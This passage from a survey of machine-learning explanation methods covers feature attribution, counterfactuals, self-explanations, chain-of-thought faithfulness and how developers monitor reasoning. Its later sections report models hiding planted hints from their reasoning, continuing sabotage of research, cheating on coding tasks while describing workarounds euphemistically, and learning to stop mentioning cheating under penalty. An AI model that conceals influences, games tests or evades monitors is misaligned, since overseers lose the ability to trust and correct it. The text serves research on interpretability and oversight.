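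Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley's rule is the only one with three attractive properties. The scores add up to the output, measured from a starting value. A missing part scores zero. If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every context, that part's score does not fall. This is a strong argument for SHAP over other ways of dividing credit. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, and the choice of v affects the result.

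To choose v, a researcher must decide what removing a word means. They could delete "not", replace it with a blank, or average the scores over other words that could take its place. These choices can produce different scores, all of which have the three properties. Some choices also require the model to process fragments such as "not very", which may be unlike anything in its training data.

The exact method must run the model on every selection of words, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n words. Three words need 8 runs, and 20 need 1,048,576. Lundberg and Lee therefore offered an approximation called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a formula to a sample of the selections, but it uses weights that lead to the Shapley values. For "not very good", it requires the formula to match the model's output for the empty and full phrases exactly and gives equal weight to the other six versions. The result is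 again −0.7, 0 and 0.1.

### Slopes and counterfactuals

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed very slightly. They hold the weights fixed and calculate ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output with respect to each number in the input. For text, thousands of numbers represent each token, and the method combines their slopes into one score. The calculation works backwards through the network, so it requires the weights.

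A slope can be misleading when an effect has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave the example of a network whose output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the output would have been 0 without the input. Their solution, called integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

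IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The method typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while following a single Shapley order for a 100-by-100-pixel image takes 10,000 runs.

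Counterfactual explanations leave out scores altogether. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of telling a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they searched for an altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

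The first term pushes the model's output towards the desired result y′, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term, d, keeps the changes small. They recommended dividing each change by how much that entry typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by €600 a month and time in a job by two years, an extra €300 a month counts as much as one more year in the job.

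Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test scores and race. For each of five students, they looked for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. One white student would have needed a test score of 34 instead of 39. For both Black students, the changes included being white, which showed that the network used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result. When the researchers used a cruder measure of the distance between the original and changed inputs, the search suggested impossible grade averages, including −1.6.

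Their search used the network's gradients, but a bank can also find counterfactuals from outputs alone, as the Vienna bank did with its applicant's income. Unlike a LIME formula, a counterfactual is a direct report of what the model does. It could still be bad advice, because a higher income on the form may raise the score, but if the applicant had to change jobs to earn more, the change might lower it.

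### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

Researchers usually display attribution scores for images as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that showed why it is unwise to trust a map because it picks out the right object, as people tended to do.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses slopes from one of the network's later layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes along the way, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained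 visible after many layers were random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original, a difference that someone looking only at the picture could easily have missed.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images much like some of the saliency maps.

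*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight it whatever the network has learned. The researchers built tasks in which only one of several objects determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the checks. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned on at least some tasks. The 2018 results still show that a convincing picture is not evidence that guided backpropagation does so in a particular case.

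### Methods that disagree

If two methods give different explanations of the same output, a user has to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered conflicting explanations. Most ignored differences in the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They worried when the top features were different, when the features were ranked differently, or when a feature raised the prediction according to one method and lowered it according to another.

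The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed severely on text. When the researchers used each method to rank the 11 most important words in a news sentence, about a quarter of its length, most pairs of methods placed under 10% of the words at the same rank. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of an image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

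Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed well with smoothed gradients, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures a slope, while the second also accounts for how far the input is from a baseline. Even two methods that both divide a total among the inputs can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all the credit to the 1, while Shapley's rule splits it equally. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

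Disagreement between explanation methods matters because users often don't know which method suits their question. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, people either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make the explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. People can also manipulate such explanations to make an unfair model appear fair.

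### What the scores cannot settle

Users often want to know how a model's output would change if they changed an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can be useless for predicting this. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

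The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of input changes the user is asking about. Its second assumption is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the input while following a different pattern, made of straight pieces, further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but purely linear models do not.

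Suppose income is the only input to a lending model. A baseline applicant who earns €2,000 a month scores 50, and another who earns €2,400 scores 54. A complete method must attribute +4 to the second applicant's income. In one model, the score rises steadily with income, so earning more would help. In another, it peaks at €2,200 and is falling at €2,400, so earning slightly more would hurt. Income gets +4 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from that number which model the bank is using.

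The general result is that, for any test based only on the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is its chance of giving the all-clear when the model doesn't. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores aren't guaranteed to beat guessing. Better access to the model wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the scores are exact.

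However, this is a worst-case result, which proves that misleading models exist but not that training usually produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. They calculated that for a simple family of curves, the attribution score would have the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test changed one pixel at a time, which is stricter than most users need.

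Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival results. That conclusion does not follow, as the zero for "very" shows. They propose instead deciding exactly what the user wants to know and running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. This is less elegant than SHAP, but it answers the user's question. For the loan applicant, it means entering a slightly higher income and checking the score.

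Other impossibility results concern features that tend to vary together, such as income and tax paid. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scoring the group as a whole can work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with most of the argument checked by computer, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on tax paid. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, a fixed ranking is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. Words in a sentence also depend heavily on one another, so scoring phrases may often make more sense than scoring single words.

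### From a score to a long reply

All these methods explain a number, such as the probability of a label, but a chatbot produces a long text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME's approach by treating the next token as the output. This suits cases where the first word determines whether the model refuses, and Kim and Kim studied refusals in a similar way. But a 250-token reply to a 50-token prompt has 250 outputs, each of which depends on the prompt and on the reply so far. Scoring every earlier token for each output gives about 44,000 scores. At 50 gradient calculations per reply token, integrated gradients would need 12,500 calculations to explain the whole reply.

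A researcher can reduce this to one number by adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens, which gives the log probability of the whole reply:

log P(reply) = Σ log p(token | prompt and reply so far)

Removing words from the prompt and measuring how the probability of the original reply changes shows how much each word contributed to that exact reply. This measure doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in substance. If deleting "please" makes the model write "Certainly" instead of "Of course", the probability of the original reply may drop sharply although the advice stays the same. Alternatively, a person or a program can rate each new reply for a chosen property, such as whether it is a refusal. That is closer to what most users want to know, but it requires many replies, and the rater can make mistakes.

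Closed reasoning models are even harder to explain from inputs and outputs, because the prompt affects the answer partly through a hidden chain of thought, and developers often withhold token probabilities too.

Direct evidence on long text is scarce. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists methods designed for models that generate text, including Progressive Inference and TextGenSHAP, which is for questions answered from retrieved documents. The models listed for these methods, T5, GPT-2 and OPT, date from 2022 or earlier, and the survey doesn't test the methods against one another. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares three methods. Integrated gradients consistently picked out words such as "wonderful", SHAP's scores varied between runs and with its settings, and an attention-based method was fast but often highlighted punctuation.

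Kancharla's test used DistilBERT, a small model, to label short film-review sentences as positive or negative, and judged the explanations partly by whether they matched human intuition. This criterion favours a method that highlights "wonderful" even if the model didn't rely on the word. The study gives little evidence of how the methods would perform on a page of text from a current chatbot, though Kancharla notes that SHAP takes a lot of computation on long inputs. For now, someone who wants to explain a chatbot's long reply is probably better off asking a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot would still recommend surgery if the patient were younger, and testing that directly.

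### Debugging and contesting decisions

Defenders of these methods can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The program classified 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program would have been useless on other text. An engineer who sees this can delete the headers and retrain the program. If LIME was wrong about "Posting", the engineer wastes an afternoon but will probably discover the mistake by testing the retrained program.

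Engineers seem to be the main users of these explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. They found that most explanations went to the staff building a model, to help them find faults, rather than to the people affected by its decisions. Some organisations withheld explanations because they conflicted with experts' judgement, were slow to compute or might reveal private data.

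Counterfactuals serve people affected by a decision better than scores do. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,900, and she already earns €3,000, she knows that the bank has the wrong figure. If it tells her that she would have got the loan with a different nationality, she has evidence for a discrimination complaint. In both cases, though, she has to trust that the bank ran the test honestly.

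### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should build readable models for decisions with serious consequences instead of explaining opaque ones. Her central argument is that a separate explanation can't be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are.

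An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race is correlated with both, so a formula that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use race. She thinks COMPAS may well be such a model, but its secrecy makes this hard to check.

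Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries on forms this long, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

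Rudin proposed a law against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which anyone deploying an opaque model would first have to prove that no readable model came close to its accuracy. The reporting rule is the easiest to enforce, since it is difficult to prove that no such readable model exists.

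The argument about faithfulness is strong against methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, but weaker against counterfactuals, which come from running the model itself. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons, including that the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the result may not be the easiest for a particular person to make. She also argues that a judge or loan officer who knows something that isn't in the data still can't tell from a counterfactual how much it should alter the result.

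Rudin's case is persuasive for courts and lenders, whose data fits in a table. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model, though she has worked mainly in areas such as health care, criminal justice and energy. Neither her case nor Cofone and Strandburg's argument for simpler models applies to chatbots. In *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), Rudin and her colleagues accept that post-hoc methods are often the only ones available for large language models.

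### A call for firmer foundations

That paper, presented in July 2026, argues that researchers should focus less on inventing methods and more on what the methods are for. Its authors used a language model to survey 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% tested explanations on people. The figures are approximate because the language model's answers matched those of human readers in only 88% of a small sample.

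They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% used feature attribution, the most popular type of method, but those users named 16 techniques. More people had chosen a method because it was easy to use than because research supported it. About 44% said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. Even so, three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. The survey may have attracted people who like these methods, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note earlier evidence that users can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

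They want each new method to have a precise objective, a claim that an experiment could refute and a test with the people it is meant to help. Among their examples of what goes wrong otherwise is LIME's σ, which users must set even though nobody has specified what it means for the explanation. Counterfactuals do better because their goal is explicit. These demands are reasonable, and they suggest that funding more methods would achieve little unless researchers also agreed on how to judge them.

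One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did with neural networks. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that anyone could see neural networks becoming more accurate, whereas explanation has no such clear measure of progress. The work of Bilodeau and colleagues suggests a measure for questions about how inputs affect outputs. Researchers could give people an explanation, ask them to predict what the model will do when a particular word or figure changes, and run the model to check their predictions.

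## Explanations a model gives of itself

Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave an answer can ask it. Asking takes no special access or statistics, and the reply usually sounds sensible. Whether the reply is faithful depends partly on what kind of text it is, and three kinds are easy to confuse.

Suppose a user asks a model whether 8,633 is prime. The model answers "No" and, when asked why, writes that 8,633 is divisible by 89. The reason is true, since 89 × 97 = 8,633, but it came after the answer and may not have influenced it. Nearly four in five odd numbers of that size aren't prime, so the model could have guessed. The reason is faithful only if divisibility affected the answer. One check is to ask about nearby primes such as 8,641. If the model answers "No" to those as well, it probably wasn't looking for divisors.

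A reasoning model would write a chain of thought first, perhaps trying one divisor after another until 89 worked. This text can affect the answer, because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for its next token. The chain of thought is faithful if its steps led to the answer and it leaves out no important influence. Researchers can test the first condition by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

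The model might also report on its own internal state by writing that it felt unsure about 8,633. This report is faithful only if something in the activations tracks uncertainty and causes the report. A model that writes "I was unsure" because people often say so about large numbers would be right only by luck. The text looks the same either way, so researchers have to measure or change the activations to tell the two cases apart.

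### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that what a model writes when someone asks it to explain an answer is not an explanation of its computation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain its output, a model runs again and predicts more text.
2. An explanation of the computation has to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output.
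3. The model can't consult any of these while it writes.
4. So what it writes can't reflect the computation, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt doesn't solve the problem. It may improve the answer, but the reason still has no connection to the mechanism.

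Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief in 2023 citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases such as Westlaw. The lawyer treated this answer as a check on the citation, but the same process had produced both.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and then asked how it had done so. The model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. When the researchers traced its activations, they found two parallel processes, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. Haiku's description was a poor account of what it had done, although it would have been a good answer to someone asking how to add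 the numbers.

Sarkar's first premise is correct, but the second is too strict to fit Sarkar's own examples. Sarkar counts LIME and SHAP as real explanations, yet both can work without access to weights, activations or training data. A model's stated reason could be tied to the model in the same way if it correctly predicted how changing the input changes the output. Sarkar mentions one study in which the scores a model gave to parts of its own input performed about as well as LIME's. LIME has weaknesses, so matching it is a modest achievement, but the result means that self-explanations can't be ruled out by definition.

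The third premise is only partly true. A model can't read its weights or look up its training data. But attention carries information from the activations at earlier tokens, not just from the words. When a model explains an answer from earlier in the same conversation, many of the intermediate results behind that answer are still available to it. Researchers need experiments to determine whether training has taught the model to use them.

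### Concepts inserted into the activations

A model's report on its internal state is hard to test because nobody knows the true state. The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey addressed this by creating a known state. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it processed a request about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for many other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a thought, added those numbers to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

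Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, reported an inserted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials when the insertion was made at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. In the successful trials, it reported an inserted thought before writing any word related to it, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own reply. Lindsey also checked that insertions didn't simply make the model say yes, by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

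These rates make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose half of all trials contain an insertion and the model denies noticing anything whenever it misses one. A report of a particular thought is almost certainly right. After a denial, the chance that the trial contained an insertion is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, only slightly lower than the 50% before the model answered.

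Another experiment bears on Sarkar's third premise. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. But the model made up this reason, since Lindsey had inserted both the word and the concept.

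Models have some access to their own internal states, but it is unreliable. The experiments don't show that a model can explain why it refused a request or recommended a treatment, because naming one strong, artificial concept is much easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences decided an answer. They also don't show that models are conscious, since a system could detect a change in its own activations without experiencing anything. The models sometimes described how the inserted thought felt, but the experiment could not check those descriptions.

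### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Sarkar was writing in 2024, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The argument is weakest for the chains of thought such models write, at least on hard problems.

A model may be asked to track a ball under one of five cups through a list of 200 swaps. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it has to write something. Unless it has learned a shortcut, it can't follow all 200 swaps without writing. It can succeed by writing down the ball's position after every few swaps and reading that position back. The written positions are then intermediate results of the computation, like the figures written down during long multiplication.

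A researcher can test whether a model relies on its notes by changing "after swap 40, cup 2" to "cup 3" and letting the model continue. A model that relies on them must end at the wrong cup, because the remaining swaps can never take two different cups to the same final position. If the model still gives the right answer, it was keeping track some other way and not using its notes.

Researchers began running tests like this on Claude models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, lists the three main changes they made to the chain of thought: cutting it short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. The results varied widely between tasks. Removing most of the reasoning rarely changed the answer on some sets of questions but often changed it on others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether they affect what the model writes next, and links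 the causal role of the reasoning to task difficulty. It also reports models bypassing the written steps. It therefore makes little sense to call a model's chain of thought faithful or unfaithful in general, since the same model may need written steps for a hard problem but not to name a capital city.

Even a chain of thought that the answer depends on is only a partial explanation. It doesn't show the internal steps that took the model from one line to the next, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a model advising on a mortgage might need its written arithmetic to reach a figure, yet use an optimistic interest rate because the customer sounded keen to buy. The chain of thought would then omit the most important influence on the figure, even though every line of the arithmetic was necessary.

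### Planted hints

To detect omissions like this, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way on 13 kinds of multiple-choice problem. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer chosen at random. The suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

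The model changed its explanation to fit its answer. One problem asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside the eighteen was plausible. Normally the model wrote that this was part of football and answered yes. When the examples favoured the other option, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to a different sport and answered no.

Those models predate training by reinforcement learning on reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Then they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek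 R1's in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives the result as less than 20%, which is true of many combinations of model and hint but not of these averages.

Claude's chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens on average) than when they mentioned it (about 1,440), so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded only correct answers made the model more faithful at first, but its faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

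These numbers are alarming as a measure of candour, but they are weaker evidence of whether written reasoning is useful. A model can easily use a multiple-choice hint without writing anything down, so the test selects the kind of influence most likely to go unmentioned. METR made this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When it replaced the simple hints with clues that were hard to decode, the models almost always wrote the decoding out. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier comparison in which the reasoning models QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

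All of these models are now old, and the closest test of a 2026 model is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026. The test planted a patient's opinion in one set of health questions. The opinion shifted the distribution of GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Turpin and colleagues had found the same basic fault in far less capable models three years earlier.

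The one difference was that GPT-6 Astra's final answers acknowledged using the planted information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have learned more about that information's influence from Astra than from Sol. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies such gaps between reasoning and answers in open-weight models.

A model's output can also conflict with its chain of thought. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which the model had to continue a task where small actions to undermine research had already begun. A later version of the model carried on with them in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it carried on, its output was much more likely than Opus 4.6's to conflict with its chain of thought. An evaluator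 with the full reasoning could spot the conflict, but customers might not, because they get a summary at most.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A chain of thought can help someone catch misbehaviour if it contains enough for a careful reader to tell what the model is doing and why. Researchers call this monitorability, and it is an easier standard to meet than complete faithfulness. For example, if a model never mentions a hint, a reader may still detect the hint's influence because the argument for the suggested answer has an obvious flaw.

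OpenAI tests how well a model's behavior can be monitored by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers introduce something that could influence the first model's answer, and the monitor judges whether it did. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. A third kind has the monitor judge a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

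The score combines two rates:

score = (share of true cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the answers a hint influenced and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flags half the answers at random scores 0.25.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the system card's description of the decrease as "substantial". Astra's score was also generally lower than Sol's when the monitor saw everything, but higher when the monitor saw only actions and answers. In this suite, monitors that read the chain of thought still did much better than monitors that didn't.

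Secrecy can't explain this decline, because OpenAI's monitor reads reasoning that the company hides from its customers, and even OpenAI now learns less from that text.

The scores depend on the monitor as well as on the model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and its researchers found by reading individual cases that some apparent differences between the two models came from the monitor's errors. One difference came mostly from two long chains of thought in which the monitor got the order of events wrong. The overall decline is probably real because it appears in many tests, but the result of any single test is less certain.

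### Why monitorability may be falling

Most of the decline came from GPT-6 Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of similar length.

OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, while Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest chains were the ones that left out the hint. These findings are compatible because the studies compared different things. Anthropic sorted chains written at one setting by whether they mentioned the hint, and a model may need more words to justify an answer the evidence doesn't support. OpenAI varied how much reasoning the models did, and a model that writes more in general gives the monitor more text to examine.

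OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra has less need, as well as less tendency, to put its reasoning into words. Its shorter reasoning therefore matters more than it would if the model were only repeating itself less. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-6 Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes no written steps, so the model did not need the text to reach its answer.

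More capable models can handle harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey gave this as a reason to expect that reading a model's text will catch fewer problems in future.

One way to measure this ability is to find tasks that a model gets right half the time with no written reasoning, and see how long they take a person. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated that this time was about three and a half minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, and that it had been doubling roughly every nine months. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended the method to 43 benchmarks in different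 fields and to newer models such as GPT-5.5. The paper warns that developers would struggle to understand the motives of a model that can reason at length without writing. Such a model's reasoning might also become less like human reasoning, because human text would no longer constrain it.

If this trend continues, the argument from the cups will apply to fewer tasks. A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it, and as models get better at reasoning without writing it down, they will need a chain of thought for fewer problems. Developers also have a commercial reason to accept the change, since every token of reasoning uses computing time and makes the customer wait.

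Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra remained harder to monitor on the questions with a patient's opinion and on a test of destructive actions even when its reasoning was as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its wording was also sometimes less revealing. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while GPT-6 Astra often presented it as an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

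Training that rewards reasoning for how it looks can produce such euphemisms. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised an experimental model when its chain of thought mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. The result gives developers a reason not to reward or penalise the text they hope to monitor, though it doesn't establish what caused GPT-6 Astra's wording.

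GPT-6 Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions and told them to write their chain of thought in a certain way, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. One reason for trusting a chain of thought was that models seemed unable to shape it, which is no longer safe to assume.

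The problem is less serious than these figures might suggest. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides the reasoning a task needs inside unrelated text, so the model still seems to write out its steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. OpenAI also found that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model can behave better while being harder to monitor, but its developer then has weaker evidence of the improvement.

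OpenAI has said it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It lists possible substitutes, including monitoring activations directly and "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct after finishing a task. A confession is a reason given after the answer, so Sarkar's doubts apply to it, although developers can train it for honesty separately from the task. They can check whether that training worked only in cases where they already know what the model did.

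## Explanations read from a model's internals

Researchers who don't want to rely on what a model writes about itself can look for an explanation in its activations. They need the model's weights to do this, so most of the work on Claude comes from Anthropic's own staff. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept, such as harmful intent, and look for whatever represents it in the network, or they can take the network apart first and then try to work out what each part does. Probes and steering usually start with a concept, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing start with the parts. With the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, researchers look for one concept per token in the model's vocabulary, so they don't have to guess beforehand which concepts will matter.

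| Method | What it outputs | How to check it by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen concept | Push the activations in the probe's direction and see whether the reply changes |
| Steering | A changed reply | Compare it with pushes of the same size in random directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features and their strengths | Turn a feature down or up |
| Circuit tracing | A diagram of how features affected one another on one prompt | Suppress or swap features in the original model |
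| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words for each layer and token | Exchange one word's direction for another's |

Here a feature is again a pattern in the model's activations.

### Probes and steering

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects prompts with and without some property and records the model's activations h for each. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

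score = w · h + b

is positive for prompts with the property and negative for the rest.

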